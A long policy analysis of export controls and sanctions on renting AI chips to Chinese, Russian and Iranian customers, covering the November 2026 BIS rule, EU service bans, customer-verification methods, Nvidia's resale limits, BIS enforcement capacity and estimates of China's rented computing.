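That estimate comes from one unnamed person, and "signed capacity" includes electricity that operators reserved on speculation and might never have used, even without the rule. Others in the industry told Mustaffa that the effect would be uneven, since Malaysian data centres also run social media and online shops. So far the visible harm has been stalled loans and halted deliveries. Reports have not identified any data centre that its owner abandoned or moved to another country because of the rule.

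### The dispute over the choice of the five

The Bureau of Industry and Security gives only one reason for choosing the five, a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion. It does not explain what a normal risk is or how it compared the five with that level.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule contains no country-by-country account of the evidence. It notes that Singapore is a distribution centre, Malaysia and Thailand have large electronics industries and Brazil is a big market, but argues that none of this shows that a country tolerates diversion. It also asks whether better enforcement of existing controls would have dealt with much of the problem without new licences.

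BIS did not accuse the five countries of tolerating diversion. It deals with tolerance separately in the rule, by threatening further measures against countries that allow evasion. A country with honest officials can still be a risky destination if its ports are busy and companies are easy to set up there.

Public events also support the choice of four of the five countries. The companies that BIS put on the Entity List in November are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and Indonesian officials found the empty racks. Other places with a reputation for re-exporting goods, such as the United Arab Emirates, needed no new listing because they were on the older list of countries that the rule restored, as Morrison Foerster describe. Nothing comparable has come to light about Brazil. TikTok's project there would be a reason to worry about rentals, but BIS gave a different reason for its choice.

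BIS may have good evidence that it can't publish during a criminal investigation. It could still release totals, such as how many chips its inspectors had failed to find in each country. The lack of a published standard matters most to the countries themselves. The rule's summary explains how the Secretary of Commerce can add a country to the five but gives no test for removing one. Singapore's government therefore cannot tell whether inspections, prosecutions or a new licensing law would be enough for removal, and Helberg's praise in December did not make this clear.

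### Japan, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Japan hosts the Osaka cluster that Tencent reportedly uses, but BIS did not include Japan in the five. Because the control on serving Chinese companies applies in Japan too, Japan's advantage over Malaysia is greatest with customers who have no connection to China. If developers move projects out of Southeast Asia, they gain little by moving the ones that depend on large Chinese tenants.

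Japan's export control law, the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, regulates goods exports and transactions that provide controlled technology. A foreign tenant that brings its own program and data seems to receive neither goods nor controlled technology.

The European Union defines exports somewhat more broadly than the United States does, but its definition does not cover renting out a bare chip. Regulation 2021/821, the EU's law on goods with both civilian and military uses, covers goods that leave the EU and also "making available in an electronic form" controlled software or technology to people outside it. A file can therefore count as exported when somebody in Shenzhen is able to open it on a server in Frankfurt, even if nobody downloads it. Chips are hardware, so they count as exported only if they leave the EU. If a Frankfurt operator rents bare H100s to a Chinese company, the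 chips stay in Germany and the operator makes none of its own controlled software or technology available. The operator would be exporting if it also installed a controlled program for the tenant or shared confidential design information.

The regulation also restricts "technical assistance", which it defines to include "any other technical service". A regulator might argue that renting out a computer is such a service. Even then, the restriction would apply only to assistance that relates both to listed items and to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, so it would not stop a Chinese company from training a commercial model.

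An older EU regulation, which Parliament kept after Brexit, defines exports from Great Britain in nearly the same words, including the phrase about making software and technology available. British law also restricts technical assistance for weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary remote use of a chip in London or Frankfurt therefore does not appear to be an export under local law, and the main limit on renting one to a Chinese company comes from the US government.

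## Do the sanctions on Russia and Iran already ban the same service?

Since 25 November 2025, the European Union has banned renting AI chips to Russian customers. An operator in Frankfurt may lawfully rent H100s to a company in Shenzhen, but not to one in Moscow. US sanctions forbid American companies to rent chips to customers in Iran, but US sanctions on Russia do not clearly ban renting out raw computing power.

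Sanctions restrict dealings with a country or person, and those dealings can include services. BIS's 2009 opinion depended on whether a cloud operator sent its tenant a controlled item. A ban on services forbids the rental itself, whether or not the operator sends such an item, and regardless of who designed the chip, how powerful it is or when it reached the data centre.

### The EU's ban on computing for Russia

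The ban is in Article 5n of Regulation 833/2014, the EU's main law restricting trade with Russia. It covered accounting and business consultancy from June 2022, IT consultancy from that October, and certain business software from December 2023. None of these restrictions stopped a European operator from renting bare GPUs to a Russian company. The European Commission's *Provision of services* (2026), a set of answers to common questions, excludes cloud services in general from IT consultancy.

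The EU's 19th package of sanctions closed that gap by adding two categories. Member states had adopted the package by 23 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 19th package of sanctions against Russia* (2025). The first category is AI services, which the regulation defines as "access to models or to platforms for their training, fine-tuning and inference". (Inference means running a finished model.) The second is "high-performance computing, including access to graphic processing unit-accelerated computing", together with quantum computing. Operators had about a month to end their existing contracts.

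According to the Commission, the second category covers GPU-powered virtual machines, "bare metal" servers, access to a cluster through an API, and time on a supercomputer. The first covers chatbots, image generators and other models that a customer uses over the internet, as well as managed platforms on which a customer trains or runs its own model. The EU sanctions on Russia therefore cover both paying for a model's answers and training on a managed platform, while US policy on China remains uncertain on both. Squire Patton Boggs' *EU Sanctions Update* adds that the ban on AI services applies regardless of the technology used to deliver them.

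Renting a single GPU to a Russian customer seems to count as high-performance computing. The Commission sets no minimum number of chips, and one of its examples is a GPU-powered virtual machine, which often runs on a single chip. An operator might argue that one GPU is too small to count, because the Commission describes the aim as blocking access to "large-scale computational power", but that argument looks weak given the example.

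The ban covers fewer kinds of customer than the American chip controls do. It applies to the Russian government and organisations established in Russia. Whether it covers a foreign subsidiary depends on who benefits from the service.

| Customer of the Frankfurt operator | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company established in Russia | Yes | The basic case |
| Its branch in Paris | Yes | A branch is legally part of the Russian company |
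| Its subsidiary in Kazakhstan, training a model for its own business | No | The subsidiary is a Kazakh company |
| The same subsidiary, training a model for its parent | Yes | The parent receives the service indirectly |
| A private individual in Russia | No | The ban covers only the government and organisations |

A Russian company's director might try to use the last line by opening an account in his own name. An operator that knew the company would use the chips would still break the law, because it would be serving the company indirectly. A separate article forbids anyone from knowingly taking part in circumvention.

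The ban applies to suppliers that are companies in the EU or EU nationals anywhere in the world. A European company that serves a Russian customer through a subsidiary in another country may be providing the service indirectly, which is also forbidden. The regulation also covers related financing, brokering and technical assistance, so a European bank presumably could not lend against a Russian tenant's contract.

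### Exemptions and later changes

Some of the EU's service bans have automatic exemptions for court proceedings or public health emergencies, but the computing ban has neither. An operator can instead ask its national authority for permission in certain cases, including:

- humanitarian work, and civil society activities that promote democracy or human rights in Russia;
- the EU's critical energy supply, and civil nuclear projects, including research;
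- systems critical to human health and safety or to the environment;
- Russian companies that a company from the EU or a partner country owns or jointly controls, if the service is for their exclusive use;
- Russian nationals' contributions to international open-source projects.

The authority has to judge each application separately, and its permission is valid only in its own country. A cloud company that wants to serve the same Russian customer from Frankfurt and Paris needs permission from both Germany and France.

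The EU has since added to its sanctions, with no reported change to the computing ban. In April 2026 the 20th package restricted cybersecurity services, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026), which the Finnish Foreign Ministry's *EU tightens sanctions with a significant 20th sanctions package* describes as managed security services. The 21st, in July, concentrated on energy, finance, trade and the arms industry, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026), although it also amended Regulation 833/2014. Xinhua's *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia* (2026) reports that the next round, proposed on 23 November, would cover finance, energy and sport, and target third countries that help Russia evade sanctions.

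### The US Treasury's narrower ban for Russia

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury agency that administers sanctions, banned some IT services to Russia from 12 September 2024. OFAC's *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determination* (2024) applies to services supplied from the United States, or by a US person anywhere, to any person located in Russia. It covers IT consultancy and design for any purpose, but it covers IT support and "cloud-based services" only for business management software and for design and manufacturing software. Russian companies that Americans own or control are exempt.

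Renting out bare GPUs does not fit easily into any of these categories. OFAC (2024) defines cloud-based services as including the delivery of software over the internet, but a tenant that brings its own program receives no software from the operator. OFAC also says that it does not aim to prohibit all IT services to Russia, and gives a subscription to cloud-based health records software as an example of a service that remains lawful.

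The ban arguably covers some GPU rentals. The word "including" leaves the definition open, and if a Russian engineering firm rented GPUs to run a computer-aided design program, which is on OFAC's list, an operator that knew this might be providing a cloud-based service for that program. This argument is weak when a laboratory trains its own AI model, so ordinary GPU rental for AI appears to fall outside the ban.

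An American cloud company may be able to rent GPUs to a Russian laboratory, but it cannot advise the laboratory on how many it needs. OFAC counts advice on hardware requirements as IT consultancy, which it bans whatever software the customer uses.

### Iran and the exception for personal communication

US sanctions on Iran prohibit US persons, and foreign companies they own or control, from supplying almost any goods or services to Iran or its government unless an exception or a licence allows it. Renting out a GPU is a service, so this general ban covers it without a specific rule on GPU rental.

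The main exception helps ordinary Iranians to communicate. In May 2013 OFAC allowed American companies to provide them with services and software for personal communication, including paid versions (OFAC, *Publication of the List of Services, Software, and Hardware Incident to Communications*, 2024). OFAC issued a new version of the exception in 2022 and moved it into the permanent regulations in May 2024. OFAC's guidance on the current text (2024) lists qualifying cloud services, such as email, video calls, social media, online games, e-learning and automated translation. Payroll and other business management software does not qualify, nor does hosting websites for commercial companies in Iran. The Iranian government can receive very little under the exception.

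Raw computing power might occasionally qualify for the Iranian exception. OFAC's guidance on a similar exception for Cuba counts virtual machines and infrastructure as a service among the cloud services that can support communication, and the online commentary *OFAC Cuba FAQ 785* (2024) says this matters for the Iranian one. An American company could perhaps rent a virtual machine to a developer who runs a messaging app for Iranians, but it could not use the exception to rent a cluster to a Tehran laboratory for physics research.

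Some cloud companies serve Iran only through their customers, for example when a Canadian company runs a news site on American servers and people in Tehran read it. OFAC expects the cloud company to confirm, using the information it ordinarily has, that its customer is not under sanctions and offers a permitted kind of service. The cloud company generally does not have to investigate the readers.

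US authorities have punished companies under these rules. In April 2021 the German software company SAP agreed to pay more than $8 million to settle cases with the Justice, Commerce and Treasury departments. SAP had let people in Iran download its software, and cloud businesses it had acquired had let about 2,360 users there access US-based services. Microsoft paid about $3.3 million in April 2023 to settle with OFAC and BIS over software and services for customers in several sanctioned places, including Iran and Crimea. Both cases mainly concerned business software, so they offer little guidance on how the agencies would treat rented AI chips.

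### A Russian laboratory looks for GPUs

Suppose a laboratory in Novosibirsk wants to rent 100 H100s for three months to train a model that predicts the properties of battery materials. It is a Russian company with Russian owners and is not on any sanctions list. At the rate in Datasection's Osaka contract, the rent would be about $670,000.

An operator in Frankfurt has to refuse the rental. The German authorities can give permission in some cases, but battery research is not one of them. They could allow the rental for the laboratory's exclusive use if a French company jointly controlled the laboratory.

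An operator in Virginia could apparently rent bare GPUs to the laboratory, because the Treasury's ban does not seem to cover them and BIS's November rule does not apply to data centres in the United States. The operator would have to make sure it was not assisting work on weapons or for military intelligence, and that OFAC had not blocked the laboratory or its owners. The laboratory might still struggle to find a willing supplier, since Amazon and Microsoft announced in March 2022 that they would take no new business in Russia.

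A Malaysian-owned operator in Johor could also accept if it already had the chips. Malaysia has not imposed sanctions on Russia, and neither the EU's ban nor the Treasury's binds a Malaysian company, though a German engineer on its staff could not take part in the deal. Russia is in Country Group D:5, so the laboratory's computing counts towards the threshold in the November rule, but 100 H100s have a TPP of about 1.58 million, 13 per cent of that threshold.

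The operator's bank may be more cautious than the operator, because few banks would risk their access to the dollar for a $670,000 payment. According to OFAC, foreign banks risk US sanctions if they handle significant transactions for anyone it has blocked under its main Russia programme. Kelley Drye's *United States Expands Sanctions and Export Controls on Russia* notes that the transaction needs no connection to the United States. The laboratory is not blocked, but OFAC's definition of Russia's "military-industrial base" also includes anyone operating in the country's technology sector, and a bank might think that covers an AI laboratory.

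A laboratory in Tehran would have fewer options. The Virginia operator would need a licence from OFAC, and so would an American company's subsidiary in Johor. The direct ban would again not cover the Malaysian-owned operator, although US sanctions on foreigners who deal with Iran might deter it.

### Banning a service or controlling a chip

| | EU ban for Russia | US ban for Iran | BIS's November 2026 rule |
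|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted act | Providing the computing | Providing almost any service | Supplying chips or changing their use |
| Who has to comply | Companies in the EU, and EU nationals anywhere | US persons, and foreign companies they own or control | Anyone who supplies or transfers a chip subject to the EAR |
| Customers | The Russian government and organisations in Russia | People and organisations in Iran, and its government | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country |
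| Minimum amount | None stated | None | More than 12 million TPP |
| Data centres in the regulator's own territory | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

A service ban leaves fewer gaps than BIS's rule but applies to fewer operators. If the United States copied the EU's model for China, American cloud companies could no longer rent ByteDance any GPUs, even in Virginia. Indosat and Datasection could still serve their Chinese tenants because they are not American companies. BIS's rule allows smaller rentals, but it also affects Indosat and Datasection because BIS's authority covers the chip wherever it is located. The Remote Access Security Act would combine the two approaches by letting BIS regulate the service wherever the chip is subject to US law.

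The EU's ban is also simpler to follow. The Frankfurt operator needs to know whether its customer is a Russian organisation or is acting for one. It does not have to add up the TPP of its chips or work out whether two of its sites are linked. Foreign subsidiaries are the difficult cases, because an operator may not be able to tell whether a model trained for a Kazakh company will end up with its Russian parent. BIS avoids that problem by covering every subsidiary of a Chinese parent, even those that serve only local customers.

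An American president may already be able to impose a service ban on China without waiting for Congress. OFAC's Russian measure rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), and a president could presumably use the same Act by declaring an emergency over Chinese access to AI computing. The Act generally exempts information and informational materials, so a company might argue that the president could not stop it from selling a model's answers. A ban on China would cost American companies far more than the Russian one, because Chinese companies are large customers of American data centres.

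If a ban bound only American companies, customers would move to operators elsewhere unless other governments adopted similar bans. Washington would probably struggle to persuade governments in Southeast Asia to do so. Singapore declines to enforce American export controls, and Malaysia has told its data centres to turn away only the seven companies that BIS moved to blacklist in November.

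## Can an operator know who is using its chips?

The EU's ban on serving Russia and the November 2026 rule both depend on somebody knowing who a data centre's customers are. That means knowing who signed the contract, who owns the company that signed, and who uses the machines. A cloud operator has a good chance of finding out if it wants to. A supplier such as Nvidia mostly has to rely on what the operator tells it.

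In the case of the engineers with the suitcases, the data centre asked its Chinese tenant to rent through a Malaysian company. The operator therefore knew who the tenant was, although an auditor who read the contract could have been misled.

### Names, owners and users

To establish who is signing, an operator can ask for an extract from the company register, the directors' identity documents and a bank account in the company's name. A shell company, which exists on paper but has no real business, can supply genuine versions of all of these. The operator can learn more by asking whether the company could plausibly need and afford the chips. At the $3.10 per chip-hour that Datasection's Osaka contract implies, 1,000 chips cost about $27 million a year, which would be an unusual commitment for a company that two people registered a month earlier.

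Ownership is harder to trace. Suppose a Shenzhen company owns 60 per cent of a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, which owns 60 per cent of the Singapore company that wants the chips. The Shenzhen company is entitled to only 36 per cent of the profits (0.6 × 0.6), but it can outvote the other shareholders at both levels, so it controls the Singapore company. An operator that checks only the first shareholder will see only an offshore company. Even a complete list of shareholders can mislead if one of them is a nominee, someone who holds shares on another person's behalf.

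For evidence of who uses the machines, an operator can look at the accounts that log in, the network addresses they come from and the people who ask for technical help. Distance offers a partial check. At the 200,000 kilometres per second that light covers in glass fibre, a customer's computer that answers a data centre in Johor within 5 milliseconds must be less than

200,000 × 0.0025 = 500 kilometres

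away, which rules out Shenzhen. But that computer may only be passing on commands from Shenzhen.

Resale can defeat all these checks. If an established Singapore reseller rents 1,000 H100s and sublets 900 of them to a company in Hangzhou, the operator's records correctly show a Singapore customer with Singapore owners, and the traffic may come from the reseller's servers. Only the reseller knows who the user is. An operator can require resellers to make the same checks and hand over their customers' names, but the operator then depends on the resellers' honesty. Commerce's January 2024 proposal would have required this of foreign resellers of American services.

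### What an operator can see without reading the data

Operators measure their machines for billing and maintenance, and these measurements show a good deal about a tenant's work. The bill alone sets an upper limit on it. If a customer rents 2,000 H100s for 60 days, or 5.18 million seconds, the chips cannot perform more than

2,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 5.18 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵

operations, even at their top 8-bit speed. At a more realistic 400 trillion operations per second each, the total is about 4 × 10²⁴, slightly more than it took to train DeepSeek-V3. The operator can therefore rule out one of the very largest training runs, but cannot tell from the bill whether the customer trained anything.

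Power use helps an operator distinguish training from other work. The chips in a large training run work in step, so they pause together. Meta, which trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 H100s, reported that such pauses could change a data centre's power use by tens of megawatts almost instantly. It also counted 466 interruptions in 54 days. When a model is answering the public, power use tends to rise and fall with its users' waking hours.

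Training a model and running a chatbot also produce different network traffic. A training job's traffic comes mostly at the start and the end, while a chatbot exchanges small messages all day. Encryption hides the content of this traffic but not its size or timing.

A large training run that nobody tries to hide should therefore be easy to recognise. Smaller jobs are harder to recognise. So is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from their scores, because much of that work looks like ordinary use of a finished model. A tenant could also disguise training by running pointless calculations during pauses to keep its power use steady.

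There are few public figures on how accurately operators can sort jobs on commercial clusters. Even a good test would raise many false alarms, because large training runs are rare. Suppose an operator has 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are large training runs, and its test classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It will catch 9 or 10 of the runs but also flag about 50 of the other 990 jobs, so roughly five out of six alarms will be false.

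The November rule covers both training and other work, so telling them apart matters less unless an operator relies on the exception for recommender systems. Measurements also cannot show what a model is for, because a run for a bank and one for a military laboratory can look identical from outside.

How much an operator can see also depends on what it rents out. An operator that rents out virtual machines controls the software they run on and can record how busy each chip is. One that rents out whole servers may see only their power use and network traffic.

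### Proposals for customer checks

Banks have long had to establish who their customers are and where their money comes from, a practice called know your customer (KYC). *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed something similar for cloud companies. A company offering enough AI chips to pass a set threshold would verify the customer and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own it), keep records, and report customers who fit a government-defined high-risk profile. The scheme was meant to let the government see who was using large amounts of computing. It did not propose barring any customers except those on the Entity List.

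In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues proposed extending the cloud company's role to security, verification and enforcement, but only for developing and using the most advanced models. They considered Commerce's January 2024 proposal broader because it would have covered foreign customers whatever they used the computing for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes much further, proposing that cloud companies log all use under each user's verified identity and refuse large amounts of computing to anyone unverified, and that regulators inspect the logs.

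Checks of this kind work best when customers lose little by answering honestly. A Chinese company that only has to register has no strong reason to hide its identity. Under the November rule, a company that answers honestly can lose access to the chips, so an operator should expect more false answers than Egan and Heim's scheme would have produced.

### The checks in BIS's licensing policies

BIS has tried to reward good checks through its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), which created a status allowing data centres that passed its vetting to receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

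The January 2026 policy on selling H200-class chips to China made customer checks a condition of getting a licence application considered case by case. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's terms, the exporter has to submit:

- a description of the buyer's KYC procedures and physical security;
- a list of the intended infrastructure as a service (IaaS) customers that are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or have an ultimate parent there;
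- confirmation that no weapons programme, military user, military intelligence service or company on the Entity List will get remote access.

The policy also covers what tenants produce with the chips. The buyer may not pass on the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone the application did not name, unless BIS agrees. It also may not give the barred users remote access to such a model.

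These terms are stricter in some ways than the November rule. They set no minimum number of chips, so an application for a data centre in Shenzhen has to list even a tenant that will use a single H200, while an operator in Osaka can rent 757 of them to Chinese companies without a licence. The terms also clearly bar companies on the Entity List from remote use, which the general regulations did not.

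But the exporter makes its list before shipping the chips, which may work for years afterwards. BIS says it will routinely check the accuracy of the certifications, but its officers can visit a site in China only if the Chinese government agrees.

### What counts as knowledge

Under both the November rule and the older end-use controls, whether a seller needs a licence depends on what it knows. BIS can infer knowledge if a person consciously disregards facts or wilfully avoids learning them, so a seller cannot protect itself by telling its staff not to ask.

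Suppose an operator in Osaka orders 800 H100s. If the operator shows the seller a contract with a Tokyo bank and nothing looks wrong, the seller probably lacks knowledge, even if the bank later turns out to be a front. If the operator refuses to name any customer and the seller delivers anyway, BIS could argue that the seller deliberately avoided learning the facts. If the operator names a month-old Singapore company whose only director lives in Hangzhou, the seller has to find out more before it delivers.

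The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has traditionally let a seller rely on a customer's word unless there is a warning sign, such as those it listed in May 2025. BIS now demands "robust due diligence", but it is not clear whether skipping these checks is illegal in itself if the customer turns out to be harmless. If the customer turns out to be Chinese, the lack of checks would be useful evidence that the seller chose not to know.

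An operator is more exposed to liability than a seller because it learns more about its customers, and over a longer period. A seller is responsible for what it knew when it delivered the chips, while an operator knows all its tenants, can total the computing they use, and may learn who owns one of them halfway through a lease. If it discovers that its Singapore tenant belongs to a Beijing company, it should at least get advice before renting that tenant more chips. It is less certain that it must stop the existing service, since it is not making a new transfer.

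### Nvidia's limit and its sellers' refusal

Nvidia set its own limit in November 2026, telling cloud operators to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*. The limit applied only to new contracts. Nvidia's sales staff and regional teams reportedly passed it on by word of mouth, and the company neither confirmed nor denied it.

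The accounts differ on what the 51 per cent measures. Stan refers to services, while Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, has a share of revenue. The difference could decide whether an operator complies. Suppose it rents 600 older chips to local firms at $1.50 an hour and 400 Blackwell chips to Chinese firms at $3.10. The Chinese firms use 40 per cent of the chips but provide

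(400 × 3.10) ÷ (400 × 3.10 + 600 × 1.50) ≈ 58 per cent

of the revenue.

After the rule took effect, companies that sell Nvidia's chips reportedly went further and told "neoclouds", firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, that they would not supply them if any of the computing power was to go to Chinese companies. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report based on two unnamed people.

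The table applies the three limits to operators in Japan, counting Nvidia's by number of chips.

| Operator's H100s | Rented to Chinese companies | Licence needed under the November rule? | Within Nvidia's limit? | Would the sellers supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | No | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 600 | No | No | No |
| 10,000 | 4,500 | Yes | Yes | No |

Nvidia's limit is a poor guide to the law, because the limit is a share and the legal threshold is a quantity. A large operator can stay well within the limit and still need a licence. The sellers' condition is safer for them than the legal threshold, since they don't have to add up anyone's total processing performance (TPP), but it excludes small customers whom the law lets operators serve. It also makes no exception for an operator that gets a licence. The law also covers tenants from Russia, Iran and the other D:5 countries,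 whereas the reports of the private limits mention only Chinese tenants.

An operator that breaks a private limit could lose its supply of chips and perhaps be sued for breach of contract. If it lies to a supplier, it may also commit fraud, the offence for which Singapore charged three men in 2025. Written questions therefore help prosecutors even when the seller cannot check the answers. A spoken demand from sales staff leaves much less evidence.

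Used chips are another problem for sellers. Stan reports that thousands of B300s have come up for sale since the rule took effect, many of them originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers. Nvidia may never have vetted the companies that buy them. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it was expanding its export control programmes (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

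### Can BIS check?

BIS has to police exports of every kind with a small staff. GAO found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in the 2013 financial year to 585 in 2024, and that BIS had no long-term plan for its workforce. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* puts the enforcement team at 247. BIS (2025) told Congress that its enforcement officers were handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each, far more than officers at comparable agencies.

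BIS has few export control officers abroad. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) puts the number at 12, with money sought for 30. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* puts it at 25 and reports that BIS now wants more than 65. That request, for the 2027 financial year, totals $450 million and 1,077 positions, including 290 more enforcement agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. Congress would have to provide the money, and new agents take time to hire and train.

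Malaysia alone has 117 approved data-centre projects. Once they were all built, an officer who visited one a week would need more than two years to see them all. An officer can count the servers in a hall and discover that some are missing, but needs contracts, ownership records and login data to learn who uses the rest. Chips that reported their own location would not identify their users either, because a rented chip stays where it is supposed to be.

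BIS can get some of this information through licensing. Operators that apply to keep serving Chinese companies will presumably have to name those customers, though the operators with the most to hide are the least likely to apply. BIS could then compare the applications with Nvidia's sales records and choose sites to visit.

Money may not be the only limit on enforcement. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former officials allege that the Commerce Department failed to act on evidence of smuggling. Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, disputed that picture in *FY27 BIS Budget*, telling a House committee in July that BIS was fulfilling its mission "more strongly than ever" and that penalties under earlier administrations had been "anemic".

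### Privacy and cost

Customers have good reasons to keep their computing private. A drug company may not want a cloud operator to record which of its teams is training what, and an AI developer may be renting from a competitor. Passport copies and login records also attract thieves, and an operator in Europe may face legal trouble if it sends them to an American agency.

Supporters of checks can reply that a threshold exempts nearly all customers. At $3.10 an hour, 757 chips cost about $20.6 million a year, so a customer near the November rule's limit is a large business. This argument is strong for Egan and Heim's scheme but weaker for the November rule if, as seems likely, an operator's Chinese customers count together towards the limit. To be sure of the total, the operator would need to know which of its small customers are Chinese too.

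Checks also cost more, relative to the sale, for small customers. BIS estimates that an electronic licence application takes about 30 minutes, but that covers only the paperwork, not the investigation behind it. If tracing a company's owners costs $2,000, the expense hardly matters on a $20 million contract. But a customer that rents one chip for a weekend pays about $150, so a full check would cost 13 times the sale. An operator could run automated checks on small customers and investigate only larger ones, or it could turn away foreigners it doesn't know.

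Companies are also getting less help from the government. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) finds that Commerce is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry, and CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) adds that official training has slowed as fines have risen. A cautious seller may therefore find it cheaper to refuse every Chinese customer than to work out which ones it may serve. The Chinese foreign ministry called for a "non-discriminatory business environment" when asked about Nvidia's reported limit. BIS could reduce the pressure to refuse everyone by publishing the checks it would accept as sufficient, but evaders would then know which checks to prepare for.

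## Does access abroad matter to Chinese AI, and is closing it worth the cost?

Checking customers and turning them away is easier to justify if Chinese AI companies depend on rented chips. Rented chips probably supply a quarter to a half of the computing power available to those companies. Nobody has counted these chips, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS gave no figure when it announced the November rule.

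### How much computing do Chinese companies rent?

Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, which they get by dividing a chip's top 8-bit speed by that of the H100. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5. In spring 2026 Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, tried to add up all the AI chips that Chinese companies own or can use remotely. The table shows the estimates in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

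| Source of computing | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented, in the United States and elsewhere | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million | 16% |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

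If the central estimates for the other three sources are right, rentals supply between 25 and 50 per cent of the total.

Zakaria could work out lawful imports from chip companies' accounts, but rentals required far more guesswork. Zakaria gave each known or suspected cluster a range of possible sizes, then added an allowance for unreported clusters. A computer repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and added them up, and the median total became the estimate. The largest unknown was a cluster in Johor where the American cloud company Oracle serves ByteDance.

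ChinaTalk also estimated the total from how much computing China's AI companies would need to train and run their models. The result was again about 2.8 million, which supports the total but is little help in working out how much of it is rented.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is based on reported rentals. For the upper one, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, subtracted chips that went to China, to companies that don't rent them out and to the leading American AI developers, and assumed that Chinese companies rent all the rest. King thinks the true amount is probably near the lower figure. King and Zakaria probably relied on many of the same press reports, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence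 than it looks.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington research institute that wants tighter controls, also estimated about 1 million for 2026. It expected rentals to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, while China's total grew from 4.6 million to 8.8 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian account of its study. Rentals would have supplied 43 per cent of that growth (1.8 million of 4.2 million). IFP published its forecast in October, before the rule, so the forecast suggests how much growth the rule could prevent. About three-quarters of the rented computing is in Southeast Asia, according to IFP figures in Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* ("China's great AI migration", 2026).

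The network delay between China and data centres abroad hardly slows training. ChinaTalk therefore seems mistaken to cite that delay as a reason to doubt that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs.

Rented computing on this scale would not fit below the November rule's threshold. At 757 H100s per data centre, ChinaTalk's central estimate would take

1,026,000 ÷ 757 ≈ 1,355

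separate data centres outside the United States.

### How much do smugglers supply?

Smuggling could replace some of the lost rentals, and may already supply more chips than ChinaTalk thought. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One of Epoch's two methods added up the amounts in alleged cases, almost 300,000 in total, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each might sell.

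Megaspeed's case shows how hard it can be to separate smuggled chips from rented ones. Epoch cites reporting that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so belong in the estimate of smuggling if they went to China, but may belong with the rentals if they were in a data centre that Nvidia did not visit.

Nanos and colleagues put the amount higher still, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. That would be enough electricity for about 1.2 million H100s, or for 900,000 of the more efficient Blackwell chips, which have the computing power of more than 2 million H100s. They point out that China reports receiving servers worth far more from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending. Part of the gap has an innocent explanation, because China counts servers made in Taiwan as Taiwanese imports even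 if they came through Malaysia, and the figures include ordinary servers. But Nanos and colleagues argue that many of the servers are too expensive to be ordinary ones.

### What does Kimi K3 show?

Kimi K3 prompted Washington to examine rentals more closely, but there is little public evidence that Moonshot AI trained it on rented chips. The White House official's accusation covered illegal purchases as well as remote use, so even if it is true, it does not show how much of the training used rented chips.

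Stanciuc concludes from Moonshot's K3 that Chinese companies could still access Blackwell chips legally. But a good benchmark score cannot show where a model was trained. Moonshot might have used chips it bought before the controls tightened, smuggled chips, rented chips or some combination. The company does not appear to have published an account of K3's training like the one DeepSeek gave for V3.

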